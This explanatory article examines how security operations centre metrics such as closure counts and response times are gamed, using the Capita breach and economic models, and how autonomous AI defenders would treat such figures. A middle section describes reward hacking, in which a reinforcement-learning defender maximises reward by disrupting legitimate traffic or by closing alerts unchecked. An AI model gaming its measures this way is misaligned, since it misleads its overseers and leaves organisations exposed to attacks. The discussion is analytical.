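# How security operations metrics are gamed, and what an autonomous defender would do with them

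## What a security operations centre does and what its numbers count

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and responds to those it finds. Companies, universities and government departments run their own SOC or pay an outside firm for the service. Managers and customers often judge a SOC by how many alerts it closes, how many tickets it handles and how fast it reacts. These figures are easy to collect, but a team can improve them without catching more attackers. Software agents now do part of the work, and developers also use numbers to train and test them, so what the numbers measure matters for agents as well as for people.

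### From detection rule to closed ticket

Sensors on the network and security programs on individual machines record activity and compare it with detection rules, which describe patterns that attackers tend to leave, such as one server trying to reach hundreds of others within seconds. A match produces an alert, an automatic notice that something on a system may be an attack. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers the alerts from all these products into one queue.

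An analyst then takes an alert from the queue and triages it, deciding whether to close it as harmless, investigate it or pass it up. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for attackers whom no rule has caught. According to *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of language models in SOCs, these tiers are customary and no formal standard prescribes them. In that paper's version, a Tier 1 analyst has at most two years' experience and follows written procedures, while a Tier 3 analyst has about six years or more.

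Most alerts end at triage. If the analyst suspects a real attack, they open a ticket, which tracks work on one or more alerts until someone closes it. Investigation establishes how the attacker got in, which accounts and machines are affected, and what the attacker did on them. Containment stops further damage, such as by cutting a machine off from the network or disabling an account. Other IT staff often handle the next step, removing the attacker's tools and restoring systems, which can take weeks for a large incident. The analyst writes up the findings and closes the ticket, or returns to investigation if new evidence appears.

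CREST's *SOC Critical Function Guide* (2022) distinguishes in-house SOCs, external ones run by a managed security service provider, and hybrids of the two. Customers of a managed provider see little of the triage and mainly receive reports. At the managed SOC studied in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on detection rules, an event becomes a reportable incident only if at least one step of an attack on the customer succeeded, so customers never hear about most failed attacks.

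No team reads every alert with care. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses four years of network alerts from the nine-person SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the SOC's tools raised about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic system that blocks suspicious addresses dealt with 45% of them, which left nearly 14,000 a day for people. Casoria and colleagues assume that a low-severity alert takes two minutes to triage. At that pace, these alerts would take about 460 working hours a day. Analysts at a SOC like this have to ignore, group or bulk-close most alerts.

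That gap is the main reason for interest in AI agents. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) studies large language model agents that triage alerts, and *SherAgent* (2026) uses a language model after triage to trace an attack from the alert back to its point of entry. In the research that Casoria and colleagues review, such models mostly work under human supervision, with little autonomy.

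### The counts and the clocks

The closure rate is the number or share of alerts or tickets that a team closes in a period. The ticket count is the number of tickets it opens or handles. TechTarget's *Key SOC metrics and KPIs* lists the number of tickets among the common SOC metrics and advises customers of outsourced SOCs to write their metrics into the contract. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, however, objects to judging a SOC by its tickets. Both measures depend heavily on what the team counts. One intrusion at NCSA in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, which a team can record as 1,101 closures for that night or group into a single ticket.

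For the time metrics, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, starts from plain questions: how long the team takes to look at something, to decide whether it is malicious, and to act. Exact definitions are harder to come by. No single standard governs which metrics a SOC should use, as Casoria and colleagues note, and for a consistent vocabulary they turn to SOC-CMM, a maturity model that many practitioners use to assess their SOCs. *Implementing a SOC metrics program*, a post on the model's own forum, puts the number of metrics in its suite at 101. The ones that matter here, as Casoria and colleagues restate them, are these:

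- Mean time to pick up runs from the detection of an alert to the start of triage. Elsewhere this usually goes by the name of time to acknowledge.
- Mean time to analyse runs from the start of the analysis of an alert to its completion.
- Mean time to respond (MTTR) runs from the identification of an incident to its hand-over to incident response.

Mean time to detect (MTTD) is the average time from the start of an attack to its detection. Nobody observes the start as it happens, so investigators have to reconstruct it later. NCSA's analysts wrote forensic reports on 227 successful attacks over twenty years. Only 96 of those reports contain both a start time and a discovery time, so an MTTD calculated from them cannot include the other 131 attacks.

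A service-level agreement (SLA) commits a team to a target, such as answering 95% of urgent alerts within an hour. Whether the team has met the target depends on what counts as "answering", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

Suppose an employee opens a malicious file at 09:00. The alert fires at 09:10. An analyst picks it up at 09:40, decides it is serious and opens a ticket at 09:50. The analyst isolates the machine at 11:00 and closes the ticket at 15:00, once the machine is clean and the notes are written. The centre can honestly report any of the following intervals as its "time to respond".

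| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time to respond | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires, 09:10 | Analyst picks it up, 09:40 | 30 minutes | Response begins when a person starts work |
| Ticket opens, 09:50 | Machine isolated, 11:00 | 70 minutes | There is no incident to respond to until someone confirms one |
| Alert fires, 09:10 | Machine isolated, 11:00 | 110 minutes | The alert is the detection, and isolation is the response |
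| Ticket opens, 09:50 | Ticket closes, 15:00 | 5 hours 10 minutes | The response lasts until the case is over |

All four have some basis in practice. UnderDefense (2025), a security vendor, measures from the first alert to the start of the response, which gives the 30 minutes if picking up the alert counts as a start. Fluency Security's *Run Your SOC like an MSSP* also uses "time to respond" only for how quickly the response starts, and has a separate "time to resolution" that ends when the case closes. Many people shorten both to MTTR. Contrast Security's *Metrics That Actually Matter* expands the same letters as mean time to remediate, and would call the half hour from 09:10 to 09:40 time to *detect*. Under SOC-CMM's definition, the incident has no time to respond until someone records a hand-over. If the analyst had called in a separate response team at 09:55, the figure would be five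 minutes.

The incident would therefore meet a one-hour SLA on the first row and miss it on the other three, even if nobody manipulates a start or end time. None of the rows covers the whole time the attacker had. TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* recommends time to contain, which is the sum of the times to detect, identify and respond. Here that is 10 plus 40 plus 70 minutes, or two hours from when the file was opened to when the machine was isolated. It is probably the most useful of these figures and the hardest to get, because it depends on knowing that the file was opened at 09:00.

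The NCSA intrusion of November 2021 shows the same spread in a real case. Yang and colleagues reconstructed it from the incident report and the alert log. At 03:42 the attacker got into a database server through an account with no password, and two minutes later downloaded three files. The first alert fired at 03:44, when the compromised server began scanning outside machines. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the attack and immediately blocked all access to and from the server. If the first alert counts as detection, the SOC took two minutes to detect the attack and almost three and a half hours to respond. If detection requires a person to understand the alert, nearly all of that time counts as detection time, and the response was immediate.

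Averages also don't separate elapsed time from time spent working. The ticket in the invented example stayed open for more than five hours, but the analyst may have spent only one hour on it, which is what Casoria and colleagues assume a high-severity alert takes. A long time to resolution can mean a slow analyst, a hard case, or a wait for a colleague in another department.

### Why correct closures are hard to verify

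The most useful figure would be the false-negative rate, the share of attack alerts that the team closed as harmless. Calculating it requires knowing which closed alerts were attacks, which the team did not know when it closed them.

Attacks are also very rare among alerts. Yang and colleagues matched NCSA's forensic reports on successful attacks, by network address and date, with the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. They found that 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%, belonged to three successful attacks. Even this small share makes the alerts look more useful than they were, because the noisy database intrusion produced 1,101 of the 1,114. The other two attacks produced twelve alerts and one.

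In the same study, at least 49% of the alerts were false positives, meaning alerts raised by harmless activity. The researchers reached this minimum by going through every category of alert with two of the SOC's analysts and writing rules that picked out only clear cases. About 2.7 million of these false positives came from security firms the SOC had hired to probe the network, and another group of more than 2.5 million consisted mostly of notices that the monitoring tool had failed to log something. A further 27% of the alerts came from real attackers whose attempts failed. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%, and they say it may include attacks the SOC missed. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network and cover only network alerts.

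Other figures have weaker evidence behind them. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports analysts' perceptions, from a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21, rather than a count of alerts. The interviewees attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", where the rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues use "false positive" only for rules that misfire, and class their 49% as benign triggers. Casoria and colleagues assume, as an input to their model, that 208 of every 1,000 alerts in a large company are genuine incidents. That figure was not measured, but it is too far from 0.01% for differences between networks alone to explain the gap. Much of the gap must come from the definition, since Yang and colleagues count only attacks that succeeded.

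If one alert in 10,000 belongs to an attack, an analyst who closes everything unread is right 99.99% of the time. A careful analyst who wrongly escalates 1% of harmless alerts will escalate about a hundred of them for each real one. This is the base-rate problem, which Ndichu and colleagues trace to earlier work by Stefan Axelsson on intrusion detection. It also makes simple checks unreliable. Suppose a manager draws 1,000 closed alerts at random from a team that has wrongly closed every attack it saw. About nine times in ten, the sample will contain no attacks, so the manager will find no mistakes.

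A supervisor could wait for the missed attacks to come to light, though by then the analyst who closed the alert may have changed jobs. Among the 96 NCSA attacks with usable dates, the SOC found 66% on the day they began. Before 2011, when the centre rebuilt its monitoring, some stayed hidden for more than 300 days; since then, nearly all the known ones have surfaced within a day. The improvement looks real, but the data include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed. Elsewhere the delays are longer. The security firm Mandiant puts the median time that attackers spend inside a network before discovery at 14 days, and IBM puts the average time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days for 2025, according to DZone, a website for software developers.

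Some attacks never enter the queue. Of eleven successful attacks on NCSA between 2018 and 2022, four raised no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from account owners, a mailing list of network administrators and other outside sources. No analyst closed anything wrongly in those four cases, and the closure figures for those days would have looked normal.

The records that might settle the matter are often the SOC's own verdicts. At the managed SOC in *Ruling the Unruly*, an alert counts as a true positive if its investigation led to an incident report. An attack that an analyst dismisses is therefore recorded as a false positive, and the more attacks the team dismisses, the worse its detection rules appear. An analyst can also recognise an attack but close the alert incorrectly. *SherAgent* reports a manual examination of 596 alerts, some of which kept recurring for more than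 a week. The paper suggests that someone had misidentified the attacker's way in or had not properly contained the attack.

### When the measure becomes the target

Managers cannot readily see the outcome they want, so they rely on what they can see, which exposes them to Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the idea as the rule that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A count of closed alerts may track useful work tolerably well while nobody's bonus or contract depends on it. Once one does, people look for the easiest way to raise the count, which may not involve looking for attackers. Gaming here means improving a measured figure in ways that do not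 serve, or that harm, the purpose it stands for. It does not require dishonesty. An analyst who takes the easy alerts first because it looks better on the dashboard is also gaming the figure.

Reinforcement learning (RL) deliberately builds a target of this sort into software, training it by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain how RL applies to network defence. The environment's state is the condition of every machine on the network. At each step, the agent observes part of that state, perhaps as one bit per machine showing whether a compromise has been detected. It then selects an action, such as scanning a machine, blocking traffic or restoring a machine to a clean copy. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The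 agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives each action a probability in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards.

Later rewards usually count for less. If *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the quantity to maximise is

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a penalty a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The choice of step therefore matters a great deal. If each step were one alert, and alerts arrived at NCSA's rate of nearly 14,000 a day after automatic blocking, then even with γ at 0.999 a penalty for an attack that surfaced the next day would carry about a millionth of its weight.

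The designers choose the rewards. In a typical scheme given by Hicks and colleagues, an agent receives −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for leaving everything alone. A high total is meant to show that the agent kept attackers out and used disruptive actions sparingly. But training uses only the total, and reinforces whatever raises it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Hicks and colleagues warn that this could happen in network defence if the simulated network contains no ordinary users. An agent may then learn to keep attackers out by measures that would badly disrupt legitimate traffic, because no one in the simulation is affected. This is much like an analyst gaming a metric, except that the analyst knows what the metric was for.

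An "autonomous defender" is any AI agent that triages alerts or acts on a network without a person approving each step. In practice, the term refers to two rather different kinds of agent. Most reinforcement learning (RL) research on autonomous defenders concerns agents that defend simulated networks. They train in a cyber gym, a simulator with a scripted attacker and sometimes scripted users, because an agent that learns from its mistakes cannot be allowed to make them on a working network. Such an agent can start with no knowledge of security and learn entirely from the simulator and its reward. It normally has no tickets to close, and the SOC's metrics affect it only if a designer writes something like them into the reward.

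Agents built on language models have already learned from large amounts of text, and they can read an alert, query the logs and write a verdict. They work on the same queue as a Tier 1 analyst, so a buyer can compare their closure rates and response times with the staff's on the same dashboard. The boundary between these agents and those trained by RL is not fixed. Ndichu and colleagues include RL among the techniques for ranking alerts, where the system adapts its priorities to analysts' feedback, and developers can also use RL to train a language model further. If they took the reward from the SOC's own records, it would be based largely on closures that nobody has checked.

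## The case for rewarding speed and volume

The argument for judging a SOC by speed and volume is that an intruder who has taken over one machine usually needs time to reach anything worth stealing or encrypting. If the defenders isolate that machine first, they lose little. Every hour an alert waits in the queue therefore adds risk, so a manager who rewards analysts for closing many alerts quickly is rewarding work that protects the organization.

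### How fast intruders move

The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access and their move to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest at 27 seconds. A SOC that took an hour over each urgent alert would be too late to stop the average intruder from reaching a second system.

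Criminal groups now specialise, so one group breaks in and hands the access to another, which may deploy ransomware. Google's Mandiant measures the time from break-in to hand-off. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The second group can start work after 22 seconds, but it often starts later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which the second group became active about 70 minutes after the infection, then destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. A team that isolated the machine within the hour would have faced a much smaller problem. For this reason, Kutscher advises defenders to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent.

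Mandiant's median dwell time, which is how long intruders go unnoticed, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to a subset of attackers who hide for longer, often in network edge devices that lack the usual monitoring. Dwell time supports the case for speed less well than breakout time does, because handling alerts faster doesn't help catch an intruder who sets off none. The companies that publish these two measures sell security services and count only the intrusions they see.

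### Staffing and enforceable promises

Managers also need to count alerts and closures to decide how many people to hire. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that security teams spend most of their time on triage and on gathering data by hand. A manager who doesn't know how many alerts arrive, or how long each takes, cannot tell whether a team is understaffed or slow.

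Customers of a managed provider need a promise they can check and enforce. They cannot easily check whether the provider closed their alerts correctly, but they can compare two timestamps. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, collected the response times promised by 16 managed SOC services on a government marketplace. Its *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives a range of 15 minutes to four hours for high-priority alerts, with an average of just over one hour. The ICO wanted the comparison for its case against Capita, a British outsourcing company. That case is probably the best evidence for watching response times.

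### The Capita breach

Capita's SOC aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts, its second-highest category, within an hour. On 22 March 2023, an employee's device downloaded a malicious file.

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | The malicious file reaches the device | – |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Security software raises a P2 alert | 0 |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | An automatic notice tells the SOC that it has missed its target | 50 minutes |
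| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs on with an administrator account for the whole domain | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| 23 March, 13:06 | Security software finds malware collecting passwords on the device | 29 hours |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC isolates the device | 58 hours 7 minutes |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out | 7 days |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The attacker starts deploying ransomware | 8 days |

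Isolating the device on 24 March achieved little, because the attacker already controlled other accounts. The attacker took nearly a terabyte of data, including records on 6,656,037 people. The ICO first proposed a fine of £45 million but settled for £14 million, and Capita admitted liability (ICO, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025).

Capita disputed the 58 hours. It argued that its software had stopped the suspicious process at once and that the SOC had raised a ticket to remove the laptop from the network. Capita's "time to respond" was either almost zero or 58 hours, depending on whether stopping the process counts as the response. The ICO noted that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned these actions, and that the process had run long enough to install two further attack tools.

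Capita also said that its SOC had been handling far more alerts than usual. In March, P2 alerts were double the average of the previous six months, and alerts of all kinds were up 22%. But the SOC had been missing its target for months before that. It answered 26% of P2 alerts within the hour in November 2022, 23% in December, 19% in January, 29% in February and 25% in March. It did worse in December and January than in March, even though there were fewer alerts. Capita missed its targets for every category of alert in both the six months before the attack and the six months after it.

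The cause was understaffing. Capita often had one analyst on each shift, while the ICO considered three typical for a company of its size. Managers knew that the SOC was struggling. In January 2023, two months before the attack, the company approved a case for investment submitted in September 2022.

The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have contained the attacker and prevented the theft. Capita had also failed to separate its most powerful administrator accounts from the rest of the network, which let the attacker move from one laptop to everything else. That weakness had come up at least three times before. Still, a simple response-time figure had shown for months that the SOC could not keep up, and anyone could read it without knowing which alerts were real attacks.

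The Capita case shows the value of measuring response times, but not that the figures would have stayed accurate if the company had rewarded staff for speed. Capita told the ICO that these were internal targets, set deliberately high, with no contractual bonus or penalty attached, so staff had little reason to make the figures look better than they were. If there had been a bonus for answering within the hour, a team with one analyst per shift could have acknowledged every alert on time without investigating any more of them.

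### Why AI tools are sold on speed

Buyers of AI triage tools tend to have the problem Capita had. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) covers a survey by the vendor Prophet Security, in which organisations facing more alerts and too few staff turn to AI to automate investigations and improve response times. They already have response times and closure counts from before the purchase, so they can see a change within weeks. A change in the number of missed attacks could take years to show up, if it ever did. Sellers can't show that change quickly either, and they know that the security manager has to justify the purchase to someone else. *Beyond the Hype*, Dropzone AI's page about a study of its own product, presents the results as "the independent data your board needs".

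The results are fairly encouraging. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), who all worked at Microsoft, studied the company's Security Copilot, a language-model assistant that summarises incidents and suggests responses. They compared 89 organisations that had adopted the assistant with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024, and measured how much more resolution time fell among adopters. By the third month, it was 30% lower than in the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant in the first two months and only just significant in the third (*p* = 0.049).

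Adopters were not chosen at random. As the researchers point out, an organisation might buy the assistant because its SOC had just received a bigger budget, and the extra staff could account for some of the improvement. The study measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident to when someone marked it resolved, and the main analysis left out anything that took more than 12 hours. Time spent waiting in the queue did not count, so the study could not have detected the kind of delay that hurt Capita. It also did not check whether the resolutions were correct.

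The Cloud Security Alliance's later study, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), addressed some of these problems by randomly assigning 148 analysts to work with or without Dropzone AI's tool. Those with the tool finished simulated investigations 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate when scored against ideal answers written by experts. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Dropzone AI supported the project as a corporate member of the Alliance, which says the company did not influence the findings. The accuracy result suggests that speed need not come at the expense of quality. But according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), the study covered only escalated alerts, where a person has to confirm a malicious finding. It did not test the far larger number of alerts that a Tier 1 analyst closes as harmless, where most wrong closures would happen.

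### An economic model of adoption

Whether a faster tool is worth buying is a separate question, which Casoria and colleagues tried to answer in October 2026 with no outside funding. They first calculate how many hours of analysts' time a SOC needs each day:

*H* = *N* × Σ (*p* × *h* × τ)

Here *N* is the number of alerts a day, and the sum runs over low, medium and high severity. For each severity, *p* is its share of alerts, *h* is the fraction of those alerts that needs a person, and τ is the time a person spends on each. At 1,000 alerts a day, the assumed 208 incidents take 10, 30 or 60 minutes each, depending on severity, for a total of about 69 hours of work. That requires close to three analysts on duty around the clock. The ICO cites a similar rule of thumb of three to five analysts per shift for about 200 alerts a day, so the assumption looks reasonable.

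A language model then changes the hours to

*H*′ = *H* × [*E*η + (1 − *E*)(1 + β)]

where *E* is the model's accuracy, η is the fraction of the original time that a task still takes when the answer is right, and β is the extra time lost when it is wrong and the analyst has to start again. Casoria and colleagues set both η and β at 0.75. The term in brackets then reduces to 1.75 − *E*, so a tool with 92% accuracy saves 17% of analysts' time, and one below 75% accuracy wastes more time than it saves. The 0.75 for η comes from measured time savings of 22–30% in security work, and both ends of that range come from Microsoft's studies of its own assistant.

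The benefit is the fall in operating cost, which is analysts' wages saved minus what the organisation pays to run the model. The researchers weighed this against the one-off cost of adoption, such as training staff and changing procedures, spread over three years. They ran 10,000 simulations for each configuration to allow for uncertainty in the inputs. Most configurations lost money. Accurate models bought through a cloud service were reliably profitable only if the one-off cost stayed below about 10% of the existing operating cost.

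Autonomy made by far the biggest difference. If correct answers need no analyst time (η = 0), a SOC can justify one-off costs of 80–90% of the operating cost for the most accurate models. Making errors instantly recognisable raises the limit only to 20%. A SOC that follows this cost model will therefore want to let the software close alerts by itself.

However, the calculation includes no benefit from catching an attack earlier. It also includes no loss from missing one, because the researchers assume that analysts notice and redo every wrong answer, and they set the rate of undetected errors to zero in their simulations. That assumption is defensible when a person reads each answer, but much less so under full autonomy, where most of the profit is.

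### Whether the closures stay correct

Casoria and colleagues calculate that if a missed attack costs $10.22 million, the average for a breach in the United States, full autonomy with the most accurate model pays off only if such misses happen less than about once every seven years. At 92% accuracy, the model would get about 17 of the 208 daily incidents wrong, or more than 40,000 over seven years. Many of those errors would be harmless, and analysts would catch others, but the SOC would lose money on full autonomy if more than one led to a breach of average cost.

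Those who favor rewarding speed can fairly reply that people make mistakes too. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. The subjects were 167 outside analysts. Analysts without the agent caught only 79% of the malicious emails. Those with it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time. Most of that gain came from letting the agent close emails it judged harmless without anyone reading them.

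The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the sample, so Bono created some by attaching a false "not malicious" verdict, with a plausible explanation, to malicious emails. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, while those working without the agent missed 17%. Bono takes this as a reason not to have people review emails the agent judges not malicious, since they mostly agree with it. He also estimates that even an agent that catches only 80% of malicious emails would not significantly reduce the share caught overall. Skipping the review is a reasonable way to save time, but it means no one would catch the malicious emails the agent closes by mistake.

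Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the breach of the software company 3CX to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. At least one study has measured their performance directly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that the researchers' own triage system took an average of 12.7 seconds per alert, and that 99.3% of the alerts it dismissed were harmless. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, it dismissed roughly a thousand, including about seven that came from attacks. A closure rate would count all these dismissals as work done. The system ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so current systems may well do better.

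## The case for judging a centre only by the attacks it catches

Capita's response times were informative partly because no bonus depended on them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government body that advises organisations on security, distrusts most SOC figures once managers start judging people by them. In April 2026 Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, published a post called *Could your choice of metrics be harming your SOC?* Steelwise's *The only SOC metric that matters, according to the NCSC* quotes his view that only one metric shows whether a SOC works: "does it detect (and respond to) attacks in a timely manner?" He thinks having no other metrics is better than having bad ones.

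### Four measures and what they reward

According to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*, Chismon objects to judging a SOC by the ticket figures of an IT service desk. On a service desk, a closed ticket usually means that a problem such as a broken printer has been fixed, and the user will complain if it hasn't. A SOC doesn't get that feedback when an analyst wrongly closes an alert, because the attacker has no reason to report the mistake.

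Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* lists the four measures Chismon rejects, including the number of tickets processed and the time taken to close them. These two encourage analysts to dismiss alerts as false positives without investigating. Casoria and colleagues assume that a low-severity alert takes two minutes and a high-severity alert takes an hour, so an analyst could close thirty minor alerts in the time needed to investigate one serious one. Chismon says some analysts call themselves "ticket monkeys", measured on how fast they click "false positive" and then shamed when they miss a real attack. Field studies also offer some evidence that analysts close alerts too readily.

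He also rejects the number of detection rules as a measure, because analysts can raise it by writing many poor ones. *From Ticket Monkey to Threat Hunting*, a post by the security vendor Secure.com, gives the example of a separate rule for every suspicious internet address. Poor rules produce more false positives, which become tickets to close.

The last of the four is the volume of logs collected. A SOC can collect a lot of data that doesn't help it detect anything, and may then keep the useful data for a shorter time. Secure.com's post retells a story about a SOC the NCSC visited, where a faulty setting had cut every entry in the largest log feed to its first 30 characters. Nobody noticed for months, and a chart of log volume would still have shown entries arriving.

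Chismon rejects time to close but accepts time to detect and time to respond. Time to close covers every ticket, and since most tickets concern harmless activity, an analyst can lower the average by dismissing tickets quickly. The other two measures cover only attacks. An analyst who dismisses an attack lengthens its time to detect, if someone eventually finds out. If nobody does, the attack has no detection time and is left out of the average, so a SOC that reports its average time to detect should also report how many known attacks it missed.

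### What the manager may still track

Chismon accepts that a SOC manager will want other figures, including ticket numbers, to follow the service from week to week. But he says the manager should not report them outside the SOC, and arguably should not show them to the analysts either. A ticket count that analysts never see is unlikely to change how they work, and the manager can still use it to see that the workload has doubled.

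He also suggests supporting measures, and rates hypothesis-led threat hunting highest. An analyst starts from what a certain kind of attacker would probably do, works out what traces this would leave, and searches the logs for them without waiting for an alert. Many hunts find nothing, but Chismon says the real output is a better understanding of the attacker's technique, along with any new alerts or fixes the analyst proposes. Another NCSC post, *Why threat hunting should matter to every board*, points out that monitoring alone cannot detect every threat. Better triage would not have caught the attacks on NCSA that raised no relevant alert.

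He recommends a hard limit on the false positive rate of detection rules. Secure.com's post describes one way to meet such a limit. An analyst might write a rule that fires whenever anyone outside the IT department runs PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, then add known exceptions until the remaining alerts are worth investigating. He would also track the percentage of relevant machines that send the right logs. He would assess analysts on how well they know the attackers, their tools and their own organisation, using signs such as completed training, threat reports acted on, and good relations with IT staff. He also wants managers to watch morale, since analysts who spend their time learning about attackers should mostly enjoy the job.

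Several of these measures would be as easy to game as ticket counts if pay depended on them. Analysts can collect certificates and mark reports as read. The limit on false positives is riskier, because the quickest way to meet it is to narrow a rule until it rarely fires, and the rule may then miss attacks. Chismon answers that only the times to detect and respond are worth reporting to outsiders, and that the other measures are there to help the manager.

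### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) derived a result close to the claim that "no metrics are better than bad metrics". They studied how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when some are easier to measure than others. Their examples include factory workers who earn a fixed amount per item and let quality slip, and teachers who would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on test scores.

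In a simple version with two tasks, an analyst spends *t*₁ hours closing alerts and *t*₂ hours investigating them. The employer pays a fixed wage β, plus α₁ for each hour's worth of closures and α₂ for each hour's worth of investigation. The analyst chooses the hours that maximise

α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ + β − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where *C* is the personal cost of the effort, which depends only on the total. An extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so the analyst will do both only if both pay the same. If the employer cannot measure investigation, α₂ is zero. Any positive α₁ then draws all the analyst's time into closing alerts. An employer who needs both tasks done has to set α₁ to zero as well and pay a fixed wage. This works only if people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which the model assumes.

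Suppose an analyst on a fixed wage works eight hours a day, and the manager asks for four hours of closing alerts and four of investigating. At 30 closures an hour, the analyst closes 120 alerts. The manager then adds a bonus of £1 per closure. Each hour of investigation now costs the analyst £30 in lost bonus, so the analyst spends the whole day closing alerts. Closures double to 240, and the analyst does no investigating. Cutting the bonus to 10p doesn't help, because an hour of investigation still costs the analyst £3.

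Real analysts would not all behave like this. Many find investigation more interesting than closing alerts, and plenty would give up £3 an hour to do it properly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general result is that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. This seems to fit a SOC, where closures are very easy to count and good judgement is very hard to measure.

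The argument is about rewards, though, and in the model a figure that affects nobody's pay or standing does no harm. It therefore supports Chismon's advice to keep ticket figures private more than it supports having no figures. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. This would be difficult at triage, where the same person decides whether an alert needs investigating and closes it.

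### Red and purple teams

Judging a SOC by the attacks it catches requires attacks, and few get into a well-defended organisation. Chismon therefore recommends simulated attacks, where the testers know exactly what they did and when.

In a red-team exercise, the testers behave like real attackers without the defenders' knowledge. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the purpose as assessing how well an organisation detects and responds to attacks. In a purple-team exercise, the testers and defenders work together. TrustedSec, a security company that runs such exercises, lets the defenders watch the attack as it happens and investigate it in their own data. It assumes that the defenders know about the test and that nobody is evaluating them.

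Chismon considers red teaming more realistic but thinks purple teaming often gives better value, because testers who don't have to hide can try more routes into the network. A purple-team exercise can show whether each technique sets off an alert, but the time to detect means little if everyone is already watching for the attack. The testers have to keep the exercise secret to learn whether an analyst would pick that alert out of the queue on an ordinary night.

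### Planting attacks automatically

Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, built a tool that does part of the testers' work. They compare it to LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, where physicists inject artificial signals to check that the detector would pick up a real one. The tool works in four steps:

1. It keeps a library of recorded network traffic. Each recording covers one phase of an attack, such as scanning for a way in, breaking in, or contacting the attacker's server.
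2. It joins recordings into a complete attack and rewrites the network addresses so that the victim appears to be a machine the SOC protects. These details also form the answer key.
3. It plays the attack into the traffic that the SOC monitors, at a time the analysts don't know. The SOC's sensors raise alerts as they would for a real attack.
4. The analysts investigate and write their report as usual, and the tool compares the report with the answer key.

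The same answer key could also score a software agent, and perhaps help to train one.

To test whether this method could detect a small change in a SOC's performance, the researchers tried it on 124 master's students in 63 groups at a university with its own SOC. After some training, the students spent 50 minutes watching alerts from recorded traffic that contained two planted attacks. One imitated Mirai, malware that breaks into devices by guessing passwords, and set off several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and set off only one.

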